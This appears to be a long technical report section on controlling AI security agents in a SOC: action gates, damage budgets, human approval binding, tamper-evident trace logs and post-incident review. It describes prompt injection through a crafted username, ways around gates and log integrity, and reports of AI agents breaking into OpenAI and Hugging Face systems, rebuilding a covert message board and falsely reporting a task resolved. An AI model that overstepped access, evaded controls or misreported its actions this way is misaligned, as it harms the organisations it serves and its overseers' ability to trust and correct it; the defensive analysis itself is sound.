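A form check accepts any valid network address, including dc-01's, the gateway's or a payment provider's. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intent and target remains open to attack, although their diagram shows the check stopping attacks on innocent machines. An agent allowed to kill processes in response to malware could also kill the EDR's own process, and one allowed to disable users could lock out the analyst on duty.

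The list itself can also be limited to safer actions. Quarantining a file keeps a copy, so deletion is unnecessary in most emergencies. *SENTINEL-RL* lets its agent act alone only when the action is reversible, and requires it to attach a script that undoes the action. It also tests each action on a simulated copy of the network to check whether the action would cut off the only name server or a critical login system. Reversible actions can still do harm, since reconnecting dc-01 doesn't make up for the hour in which employees couldn't log in. The undo script also has to work while dc-01 is offline.

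### Agent-Lock

Agent-Lock, which Addington presented in February 2026, checks the target as well as the form of an action. It has three stages:

- Stage 0 removes or escapes text that resembles instructions and records the source of each field.
- Stage 1 checks each proposed action against the SOC's rules and its records of machines, users and approved changes.
- Stage 2 checks sequences of actions, because several harmless steps can add up to an outage.

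The agent must submit each action in a fixed format, the action schema, which includes the type of action, the target, a reason, a risk level, the supporting evidence and a plan for undoing the action. For each item of evidence, the agent gives a source and a log entry. Ordinary code then allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

The most important rule protects Tier-0 assets:

if the action is disruptive and its target is Tier-0, block it

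Addington proves that an agent subject to this rule can't disrupt a Tier-0 asset through such an action. An action runs only if the code returns "allow", and the code always returns "block" for a disruptive action on a Tier-0 asset, whatever the logs contain. Crafted evidence can change what the agent proposes, but not the rule or the list of assets.

The proof assumes that the list labels every Tier-0 asset correctly, that each action has only its expected effects, and that the attacker can't change Agent-Lock or the list and can alter at most one log record per decision. The one-record limit seems unnecessary, since the rule doesn't use the logs. The accuracy of the list matters much more. Agent-Lock treats any unlisted machine as Tier-0, which protects a forgotten server but also an intruder's unregistered laptop. It updates the list hourly and keeps labels in a cache for up to another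 hour, so a server that has just taken on a critical role could go unprotected for nearly two hours.

It also matters which actions count as "disruptive". Addington's examples are isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules, and the sample code covers only the first two. Neither includes blocking an address, so an agent that couldn't isolate dc-01 might still cut it off by blocking its address at a firewall. A separate reachability rule in Stage 2 should prevent this, because it blocks any sequence of actions that would disconnect the SOC from essential monitoring or identity systems.

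Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, with GPT-4 as the agent and five runs per incident:

| Measure | No protection | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action carried out, 20 real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action carried out, 15 harmless anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action carried out, 15 adversarial cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock refused 6% of valid actions and added an average of 54 milliseconds per check. The format check alone achieved little, which supports checking targets and evidence as well. There were no violations in 15 cases, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 20%, and the repeated runs add less information than new cases would.

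The 22% is also hard to reconcile with the eight planted instructions that succeeded with only the provenance check switched off, since eight is more than half of the 15 adversarial cases. The 22% may be a share of all 50 incidents. The unprotected agent would then have failed in 11 of the 15 adversarial cases, and the improvement would be larger than it appears in the table.

The experiments measured only Stage 1, so they provide no evidence about how well Agent-Lock cleans logs, limits sequences of actions or predicts a loss of reachability.

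If an intruder really has taken over dc-01, the Tier-0 rule also blocks the correct response, a drawback the test didn't measure. In Agent-Lock's main loop, "block" returns an error to the agent and adds a log entry, but only "escalate" alerts a person. A correct warning about the most important server could therefore go unread. Returning "escalate" for Tier-0 assets would protect dc-01 from the agent just as well and would also alert someone who can decide what to do.

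### Limits on how many systems an agent can affect

A rule about single targets doesn't prevent an agent from isolating every laptop in the company, one allowed action at a time. Agent-Lock escalates when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. This stops a sudden burst, but an agent taking three actions a minute could affect 180 machines in an hour without triggering escalation. Addington also proposes quotas over longer periods, but gives no values for them.

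A simple count treats a laptop and a database server alike. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the damage that losing it would do. An agent may act on a resource r only if

weight(r) ≤ budget − amount already spent

Suppose a laptop has a weight of 0.02, web-04 has 0.2 and dc-01 has 1, and the agent's hourly budget is 0.3. The agent could isolate 15 laptops, or web-04 and five laptops, but never dc-01. The software deducts the weight before the action runs, so two simultaneous requests can't use the same part of the budget. A sub-agent starts with its parent's usage counted against it and can't have a higher ceiling, so an agent can't gain a fresh budget by delegating. Sub-agents that run in parallel need a shared counter, or each could use the whole remaining budget.

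*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) treats its own budget ceilings as test values and recommends that organisations base real ones on their service targets, rules for approving changes and number of available analysts. It also requires a way to escalate when the budget runs out. Without one, an attacker could use false alarms to make the agent use up its budget acting on laptops, then attack while it can't respond. A SOC can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for actions supported by independent evidence.

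### What the limits do for web-04 and dc-01

Suppose the username typed on web-04 has completely misled the agent. What happens next depends on what the agent proposes:

| Proposal | Limit that applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate dc-01 | Tier-0 rule | Refused |
| Block dc-01's address | Evidence check and reachability rule | Refused if both work as designed |
| Isolate all the laptops that recently used dc-01 | Hourly budget | Stops after 15 laptops |
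| Close the alert as harmless | None | The intruder keeps web-04 |

The evidence check in Agent-Lock's sample code takes the name of the source from the agent's own request. A misled agent could therefore cite the EDR as the source of a claim that came from the username field, and the check wouldn't detect the mistake. The gate should fetch the log entry itself and check which field contains the claim.

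The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. An agent needs no privileges to leave an intruder alone, so restricting its containment actions can't prevent this. But a SOC can also restrict how the agent closes alerts. For example, the agent could be allowed to lower an alert's priority but need a second check to close it, or software could send a random sample of closed alerts to an analyst. Either measure takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

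### What human approval can and can't catch

Many designs leave the most dangerous actions to a person. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people make such decisions. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions that an AI agent had proposed in office tasks, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer had one of four approval screens:

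| Approval screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When the prompt gave only a short description, as is usual, reviewers stopped just 45% of unsafe actions. They did better with more evidence, but took about twice as long. The linked version led to fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, but the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. The reviewers were volunteers, not security analysts, and they faced far more unsafe requests than an analyst would, which probably made them more alert.

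Even 33 seconds is longer than the fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded, and it doesn't include the time a request waits in a queue. If one in ten of a SOC's 4,484 daily alerts led to a request, reviewing them at 33 seconds each would take about four hours a day.

People respond to this load by reading less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents that handle files and found that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Cyber Security News (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are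 probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it shows how rarely they have a reason to refuse.

A SOC can keep approval meaningful by requesting it rarely. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage clusters of servers. The agents may read and propose changes freely, but they need approval to change live systems and may not delete anything on them.

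It also ties each approval to one exact action. The software calculates a hash of the tool and its arguments, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. An approval for "isolate, web-04" therefore doesn't match a request for "isolate, dc-01". Without this link, an agent could get approval for a harmless action and then run a different one. Approvals also expire if nobody uses them.

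Jing found that the fingerprint has to cover the file that will run. An early version checked only the description of the action, so it ran files that had changed after approval. When the executor also checked the file's exact contents just before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of 31 attempts to alter or misuse an approved action, up from 61.3%. Each approval must also expire after one use. When Jing added that rule, the share of blocked attempts to reuse an old approval rose from 77.8% to 100%.

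Binding guarantees that only the action the analyst approved runs, but the analyst may still approve the wrong action. A request that reads "isolate dc-01: source of intrusion" repeats the attacker's claim. The analyst is much more likely to refuse if the software adds that the claim appears only in a username that somebody typed on web-04.

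## Trace integrity: records that show tampering

If an analyst approves the wrong isolation or an agent wrongly closes an alert, the SOC needs the agent's trace, the ordered record of what the agent read, decided and did, to work out what went wrong. An intruder has good reason to alter a trace, such as to remove web-04 or make a refused action look approved. A trace has integrity if it is complete and the SOC can detect any later change to it.

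### What a useful trace contains

| Item | Example | Why the SOC needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact evidence read | The login entry as the model received it, with a link to the original | A summary can hide that the claim about dc-01 came from a username |
| Trust labels | Username untrusted, source field trusted | They show how the software had classified each field at the time |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tool definitions and policy | A newer model or policy may decide differently |
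| Proposed action | Isolate dc-01 | It reveals a misled agent even if the gate refused |
| Permission decision | Refused under the Tier-0 rule | It shows which rule or person stopped or allowed the action |
| Command sent | None, or the exact call to the EDR | The command can differ from the proposal |
| Observed result | The EDR's reply | The agent's own account may be wrong |

The Ghostjacking demonstration shows why the last row matters. The agent handed the company's domain to the attacker and then reported the issue as resolved.

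*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder with eight fields, which cover most of this list and also record who delegated the task to the agent. Separate fields also make a trace easier to search. In one test, the goal was to find the security check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of plain logs returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the field for policy decisions returned only that one.

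### A chain of three records

A hash chain makes changes visible by including each record's hash in the calculation of the next:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 hexadecimal digits. To show the principle, this example uses a toy function that adds the record's length in characters to the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 41 and keeps the last three digits. For the first record, the previous hash is 0.

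| Record | Text | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | source: web-04 | 41 × (0 + 14) = 574 | 574 |
| 2 | propose: isolate dc-01 | 41 × (574 + 22) = 24,436 | 436 |
| 3 | gate: refused | 41 × (436 + 13) = 18,409 | 409 |

Suppose the intruder wants investigators to ignore web-04 and changes the first record to "source: dc-01". That text has 13 characters, so its hash is 41 × 13 = 533, which doesn't match the stored 574. If the intruder replaces 574 with 533, the mismatch moves to the second record, whose stored hash is 436 but should now be 755.

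The toy function would miss a change to "source: web-05", because the length stays the same. SHA-256 is designed to make finding a second record with the same hash infeasible.

The recorder also has to convert each record into bytes the same way every time. If one program writes the time before the source and another writes it after, they compute different hashes for the same facts, and the check raises a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore use a binary format with a fixed field order.

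### An intruder who rewrites the whole chain

Nothing in the formula is secret, so an intruder who controls the whole log can change the first record and then replace all three hashes with 533, 755 and 488. The new chain is consistent, so checking the log alone would not reveal the change.

Anchoring prevents this by storing a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't write. If the SOC sent the value 409 to an outside system when the recorder wrote the third record, a later check would produce 488 instead and expose the change. The outside system can be write-once storage, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They consider a public blockchain useful when two organisations in dispute never agreed on a neutral party to keep the hashes. A SOC that only wants to check its own agent can therefore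 use storage with separate administrators. Outsiders would still have to trust the company, because a log's operator remains a trusted party even if the log is append-only, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

With digital signatures, the recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can write to the log's storage but doesn't have the private key can't forge or alter a record without detection. Signatures don't protect against an intruder who takes over the recorder itself and uses the real key to sign a new history.

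### Keys that the recorder destroys

Forward integrity protects the records written before a break-in, even from an intruder who steals the recorder's current key. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed the approach in work that dates back to the 1990s. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a similar system, which combines changing keys with a hash chain:

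1. The recorder and a trusted server share a secret starting key, k₁.
2. For each record, the recorder computes a tag, t_i = MAC(k_i, h_i). A MAC (message authentication code) is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without the key.
3. The recorder computes the next key, k_(i+1) = F(k_i). The function F is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
4. The recorder erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over the recorder after the second record finds only k₃. The intruder can use k₃ to write a false third record with a valid tag, but can't work backwards to k₂ or k₁. If the intruder changes "web-04" in the first record, its tag no longer matches. The server, which still has k₁, can compute every later key and find the mismatch.

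The recorder has to erase its old keys completely. An intruder who finds last week's key in an old snapshot of the machine can forge every record made since then.

The server also has to check every tag. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes an attack that is possible if an analyst checks the hash chain on the spot and sends the server only the last hash and tag. An intruder with the current key can change an earlier record, recompute the hashes and produce a valid last tag, so the altered log passes the quick check. The server detects the change only when it receives the full log, and by then the SOC may have acted on the false version.

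Forward integrity does not protect records written after the takeover, because the intruder then holds every key the recorder will use. Ma and Tsudik note that this changes only if a remote server or trusted hardware helps renew the keys.

### Deleted endings

In the example, an intruder could delete the third record. The hashes 574 and 436 would still match their records, and both tags would still be valid. The trace would then end with a proposal to isolate dc-01 and contain no sign that the gate refused it. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, because intruders want to delete the entries from just before they gained control. They found that neither Bellare and Yee's scheme nor Schneier and Kelsey's prevents it while the log is still on the compromised machine.

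Their solution combines all the tags into a single running tag:

a_i = combine(a_(i-1), t_i)

After each step, the recorder erases the previous running tag and the individual tag. To pass off the first two records as the whole log, an intruder would need a₂, which no longer exists. However, erasing the individual tags means nobody can check one record without checking all of them. Keeping these tags would solve that problem, but in the basic scheme an intruder could then combine the first two into a new running tag. Ma and Tsudik developed an extension that prevents this.

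A simpler option for a SOC with an outside anchor is to store the number of records there along with the latest hash. If the anchored count is three and the log contains two records, the SOC can tell that one is missing. This protects only records written before the last anchor.

### Actions that never reached the record

All these methods detect changes to records that exist. Suppose the agent isolates dc-01 and the harness never writes a record of it. The next record links to the last one the harness wrote, so the chain has no gap, and every signature and anchor is valid.

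A log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so an auditor can't confirm from the log alone that it contains every action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore treats completeness as a separate requirement, which calls for a second record that the agent does not write.

For containment, the EDR's own list of isolation commands can serve as the second record, and the SOC should compare it with the trace. If the EDR isolated a machine and the trace has no matching entry, somebody bypassed the recorder or suppressed the entry. If the trace contains an isolation that the EDR never performed, the command failed or the entry is false. The EDR has to log which program sent each command, or the SOC can't tell the agent's actions from the analysts'.

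*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes numbering events at points the agent can't avoid, such as calls to the model, calls to tools and messages to other agents. A component outside the agent's control assigns the numbers. If a log contains tool calls 56 and 58, an investigator can tell that 57 is missing. But if an action does bypass the numbering point, it never gets a number and leaves no gap.

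### When a trace is provably complete

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, work out the conditions under which no action can escape the trace. Their design, published in July 2026, divides the work among four components. A planner, which is the language model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or denies it, an effector carries it out, and a recorder adds each event to a signed hash chain. They prove that the trace contains every lasting change to the systems it covers if:

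- only the effector's credentials can make such a change
- the effector sends the event to the recorder before each change and waits for a signed receipt
- nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key

Every change needs the effector, and the effector makes no change without a receipt. Nobody can forge a receipt, so the recorder must have sealed the event before the change takes place.

Many SOCs would fail the first condition. If analysts can use the EDR's own console to isolate machines, an intruder with an analyst's password can isolate dc-01 without leaving a record in the trace. The SOC could send manual isolations through the effector as well, or claim that the trace is complete only for actions the agent takes with its own credentials.

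Closing an alert changes a record in the SOC's case-management system, so if the trace doesn't cover that system, the agent can close the alert about web-04 without a trace entry. An agent that reads the alert and decides to do nothing makes no change, so the proof doesn't guarantee a record of that decision.

Waiting for a receipt also makes containment depend on the recorder. An attacker who overloads or crashes the recorder stops the agent from isolating anything.

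Completeness is one of seven assumptions behind the paper's main theorem. The others are:

- nobody can forge a signature
- nobody can find two inputs with the same hash
- the gateway is uncompromised
- the recorder is uncompromised
- each step declares everything it depends on
- the recorder's clock never runs backwards

The theorem limits the chance that a trace passes every check although the system broke one of its guarantees:

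probability ≤ ε(cryptography) + ε(completeness) + ε(inputs) + ε(clock)

Each ε is the probability of one kind of failure. Good cryptography makes the first term negligible, but the other three depend on how carefully the company runs its systems. If one run in a thousand includes a change that bypasses the recorder, the limit can't fall below 0.1%, however strong the signatures are. The term for inputs is particularly important for crafted evidence, because the checking program can't detect from the trace that the agent read an undeclared input.

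Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials of each of two attacks on a prototype: altering traces and making changes without the gateway's permission. The checking program rejected every attack and accepted all the unaltered traces. But the unauthorised changes in these tests each left an event in the trace that the program could reject. A change that leaves no event would pass, so the tests don't show that the trace is complete.

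The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which is negligible in an investigation that takes a minute. A typical trace of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, not counting the evidence itself, which could need up to 100 times as much space. At that maximum, a SOC with 4,484 alerts a day would produce about half a gigabyte of evidence daily, which it could easily store.

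### Agent Flight Recorder

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, published in September 2026, combines a hash chain with outside anchoring. It groups every 100 events into an epoch and builds a Merkle tree over them. This means that it hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains, the Merkle root M. An auditor who wants to confirm that one event belongs to the epoch then needs seven other hashes instead of all 100 events. The recorder also links the epochs:

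R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))

It publishes each R_t on a public blockchain. The events stay off the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt each one with a separate key, so a company can show an auditor three events without revealing the rest.

The researchers tried four attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Attack | Detected by the chain alone | With the Merkle tree | With anchoring |
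|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last event. Each event in this format stores only the hash of the one before it, so no stored hash covers the last one. In a fork, an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Checking the anchor is the only way to tell which version is the original.

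The percentages for the chain alone apply to an intruder who changes an event and leaves the later hashes unchanged. An intruder who recomputes the chain would escape detection every time, as in the three-record example. The figures with anchoring are more meaningful, but they also come from a favourable case, because a log of 10,000 events divides exactly into 100 epochs and even the last event was in a finished epoch. In a live system, up to 99 of the most recent events have no anchor yet, and these are the events an intruder who has just broken in most wants to change. At one event per second, this gap lasts at most 100 seconds. But a SOC agent works in bursts, so the last steps of an investigation could stay unanchored for much longer. The recorder could close the gap by also anchoring at the end of each investigation.

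The overhead of protecting a trace is too small to justify leaving it unprotected. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, which a live system could do in the background. At the assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

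Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because the recorder can't record an action that bypasses it. A SOC would have to combine the recorder with something like Rhodes and Kang's rule about credentials. The SOC would also need a safe copy of the events, because if they are lost, the anchor proves only that a log once existed.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

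Agent traces have no agreed standard yet, so every product can record its agents' actions in its own format, which makes it hard to check a case that involves several products. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its header lists a standard as the intended result, but the IETF's page for the draft lists it as an individual submission that no part of the organisation has adopted. A separate draft on the IETF's site proposes an architecture for auditing how agents delegate work. The IETF also has a request for a meeting on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, whose agenda includes a proposed charter for a working group.

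Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the previous record's hash. The August version adds a field for whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. The recorder must log a refusal before the action would have run, because a log written afterwards can't prove that any check took place in time. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record of the permission before each change and a record of the result afterwards.

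The format leaves out much of what a SOC needs. Its "trust level" describes how well others can verify the agent's identity, and no field records how trustworthy the evidence is. The model's name is optional. To protect privacy, records contain hashes of the evidence and of each command's parameters instead of the text. A record can therefore show that the agent called the isolation tool without showing which machine it isolated. An investigator could hash the name of every machine in the company and look for a match, but this also means the hashes do little to hide anything guessable, such as a username or network address. The draft lets companies keep the full text in a separate system linked to the trace, which a SOC would need to do.

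Some of the protections are weaker than they look:

- The draft recommends an independent recorder for agents with a verified identity but doesn't require one. It advises that recorder to sign with its own key, yet the verification steps use the agent's key, so a program that follows them literally would reject the recorder's signatures.
- If a session has no closing record, monitoring software should add one that gives a crash as the cause. An intruder who deletes the end of a trace could therefore make it look like a crash.
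- When a company erases personal data, it replaces the record with a "tombstone" that contains the original hash, and the checking program accepts the resulting break in the chain. The old signature doesn't match the new content, and the draft doesn't require a new one. An intruder with access to the log could thus present the removal of evidence as a privacy request.

An outside anchor and a separate copy of the log would expose the last two tricks. The draft recommends both.

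### False evidence and stated reasons

An intact trace, like a signed log entry, can still contain the intruder's false statement about dc-01. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge a similar limit for permissions. Their check confirms that an action stayed within the rules, even if the rules allowed something harmful.

A trace also can't prove why the model acted. The agent might write that it proposed isolating dc-01 because of unusual traffic, when in fact the username changed its output. If the trace includes this explanation, the hash chain proves only that the agent produced it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records, partly because AI companies may forbid customers to log it. Sardianos and colleagues keep explanations in the record but don't accept them as evidence of why the model acted, citing research in which models' stated reasons did not match what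 determined their behaviour.

They propose to test causes by running the agent again from the recorded inputs and removing one item at a time:

effect of an item = P(action with the item) − P(action without it)

If the agent proposes isolating dc-01 in 18 of 20 reruns with the username and in 1 of 20 without it, the username's estimated effect is 90% − 5% = 85 percentage points. Rerunning the agent this way requires the exact evidence, the tools' replies and access to the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn. The comparison can also miss a cause when the attacker has planted several. If web-04 had also sent a forged report about dc-01, removing only the username might change nothing, because the report alone could be enough to mislead the agent, and the investigator would have to remove both.

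## Using the record to review and reverse access and containment decisions

Analysts usually have to decide quickly whether to undo an agent's mistake, but they can wait until the next day to find out exactly why it happened. If the agent wrongly isolated dc-01, employees can't log in until someone reconnects it. If it wrongly granted access or closed an alert, an intruder may be inside the network with nobody looking. Analysts who review actions afterwards have to decide while the harm grows, whereas refusing a doubtful action in advance does little harm. The trace is often the quickest way to learn what the action was based on.

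### Reviewing the isolation of dc-01

Suppose the company in the example has no Tier-0 rule. The agent treats the username typed on web-04 as genuine and isolates dc-01 at 10:02. By 10:10 the help desk has received dozens of calls, and an analyst starts a review.

The analyst first checks the EDR's command list, because the agent's own report may be wrong, as the "resolved" report was in the Ghostjacking demonstration. The list shows that the agent's account isolated dc-01 at 10:02 and that nobody has reversed the isolation. If the list contained no such command, the analyst would need to look for another cause of the outage.

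The only support for the isolation in the trace is a claim, taken from the username field of one log entry, that dc-01 is the source of the intrusion. The analyst opens the original entry in the SIEM and finds that somebody on web-04 typed the claim into a login prompt.

This removes the reason for suspecting dc-01 but doesn't prove that it is clean, so the analyst also checks records that an intruder on web-04 couldn't have written, such as the firewall's log and the EDR's data from dc-01. Many EDR products stay connected to a machine they have isolated, so the analyst can check these records before reconnecting dc-01.

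### Finding every action that relied on the username

The agent took other actions that morning:

| Time | Action | What the agent relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | Blocked an outside address that web-04 had contacted | Firewall record |
| 10:02 | Isolated dc-01 | The username |
| 10:03 | Closed the alert about web-04 as a side effect of the attack on dc-01 | A summary that repeats the username's claim |
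| 10:05 | Disabled an administrator who had recently used dc-01 | The isolation of dc-01 |
| 10:07 | Opened a firewall path from web-04 to a spare identity server, to keep the website's logins working | The isolation of dc-01 |

A search for actions that cite the log entry finds only the isolation. To find the others, the analyst needs a dependence query, which follows the links from one record to the next:

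1. Start a list with the false entry.
2. Add every summary, claim and action that used something on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The first pass adds the isolation and the summary. The second adds the closed alert, the disabled account and the firewall path. The third adds nothing. The 09:58 block does not appear in any of the passes, so it can stay in place.

An action on the list needs review but isn't necessarily wrong. If the administrator's account had also logged in from an unfamiliar country, for example, that might justify disabling it anyway. The gate can help by reapplying its rules without the false entry.

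The analyst closes the firewall path first, because the intruder could be using it to attack the spare server. The analyst then reopens the alert and isolates web-04, since a false accusation typed there is strong evidence that someone hostile controls it. Finally, the analyst quickly checks the independent records and brings dc-01 back online.

One false entry also casts doubt on everything else its writer could have produced. A second query should therefore start from all the usernames submitted from web-04 and all of web-04's reports about itself and its neighbours. This query is possible only if the trace records who could have written each field.

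AgentTrace, an early open-source tool for investigating incidents that involve AI agents, builds a graph of such links from several kinds of log. Its developers have tested it only on synthetic data, so its value in a real incident is unknown. Query results also depend on which links the software stored. If it linked each action to everything in the agent's context window, a query may return most of the agent's actions that day. If it linked each action only to the evidence the agent cited, a query can miss actions for which a misled agent cited the wrong source. Storing both kinds of link lets an analyst start with the cited evidence and then check the longer list.

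### Reconnecting a machine too soon

Before reconnecting a machine, the analyst can ask for one more check. Let p be the probability that the machine is compromised, W the cost of keeping it offline during the check, and D the damage an intruder could do during that time if the machine were online. Reconnecting it at once is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × W > p × D, or equivalently p < W ÷ (W + D)

Suppose keeping dc-01 offline for a half-hour check costs €200,000 in lost work, and D is €500,000, as in the earlier cost example. The threshold for keeping it offline is then about 29%. Without the claim in the username, the probability falls back to near 1%, so the analyst should reconnect dc-01 and continue checking while it runs. Reports from two independent sensors, which raised the probability to 80% in the earlier calculation, would justify keeping it offline. For a laptop, if the check costs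 €50 and D is €10,000, the threshold is 0.5%, so the laptop should stay isolated during the check even at a probability of 1%.

An attacker can also try to cause a reversal. After the analyst isolates web-04, the intruder could submit a support ticket from another machine, claiming that the isolation was a mistake and asking for web-04 to be reconnected. The gate should require the same quality of evidence for reconnecting a machine as for isolating it. This also applies to undo scripts, which make a mistaken reversal as quick as a mistaken isolation.

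OpenAI restored a system too soon in July 2026. During internal tests and training, its AI agents had compromised Artifactory, a store of software packages, and used it as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board, patched the flaw and resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem. Two days later the agents had rebuilt the board by a completely different method. A reviewer can make the same mistake by reconnecting web-04 once the stolen password no longer works, without checking whether the intruder has another way in.

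### Whether to continue when recording fails

In Rhodes and Kang's design, crashing the recorder stops all containment. If the agent instead keeps acting after a crash, an attacker can crash the recorder to keep the agent's next actions out of the trace, and a later dependence query would miss them.

Whether the agent may keep acting while the recorder is down can depend on the action. Isolating an ordinary laptop is easy to reverse, and the EDR keeps its own list of isolations, so the agent can keep isolating laptops up to a small fixed number. It should stop granting access, closing alerts, deleting data and touching Tier-0 assets until the recorder works again or a person takes over. It can keep searching and proposing actions throughout.

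Meanwhile the harness can save events to a local file. When the recorder is working again, software should compare this file with the EDR's list and add the missing events, marked as late. A person should also be alerted as soon as the recorder fails, because the crash may be part of the attack.

### Attacker text in the trace

A useful trace contains the exact evidence the agent read, including the sentence that misled it. If the SOC asks a second model to review the isolation of dc-01, that model reads the same sentence, along with the first agent's summary and proposal, which repeat the claim as the company's own finding. An attacker who expects a review can also target the reviewer, for instance by writing in a username that a senior analyst has already confirmed the isolation.

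Ordinary code can do the most important steps without interpreting any of this text. It can look up the isolation in the EDR, follow the link to the username field and run the dependence query. AgentTrace likewise uses only fixed rules to detect attacks. A model can help explain an unfamiliar script or summarise a long investigation, but it should link each claim to a record and should not be able to reverse an action. The human reviewer should also see the original field, because a misled model's summary can mislead the reviewer.

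### The Hugging Face intrusion

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which then had to reconstruct thousands of their actions. OpenAI confirmed in a technical report that it had not intended the break-in. The AI agents were the intruders, and Hugging Face's own analysis agents had not wrongly isolated anything. The case therefore provides evidence about investigating large numbers of agent actions, but not about how often crafted evidence leads to a wrong containment.

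The summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). These fall on five calendar days, but the company later corrected its wording on the duration. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

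The investigators retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. They matched the actions in these logs with records from Hugging Face's own platform, much as a SOC would compare a trace with the EDR's list. They could reconstruct the order of events, the commands and most of the encrypted payloads. The 17,600 actions are only those they recovered, so the true total may be higher.

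Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a language model that triages security records, and credits the correlation of its signals with revealing the compromise. But the response was slow. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools had produced signals, but the alerts were rated too low in severity for anyone to connect them during the attack. The company has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

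Analysis agents then went through the log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source recorder for AI agents, calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break.

The investigators first sent the log to commercial models, whose guardrails blocked it because it contained the attackers' commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. A SOC that plans to review traces with AI should test a self-hosted model in advance, because a trace of a real attack will contain similar text.

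According to noze, a plain scan of the logs found only 25% of the secrets the agents had taken, and the rest became readable only after the investigators reproduced the agents' encoding. Revoking only the credentials found by such a scan would leave three-quarters of the stolen ones valid. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and rebuilt the compromised machines. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organisation, also recommends rebuilding from known-good copies rather than relying on a reconstructed attack path. The page describes the log as full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled malware.

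Later investigations suggest how far to trust the reconstruction. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described a public list of web links from which its researchers decoded more than 80,000 attack payloads. Hugging Face had not known about the list, but told the researchers that it already had the same payloads.

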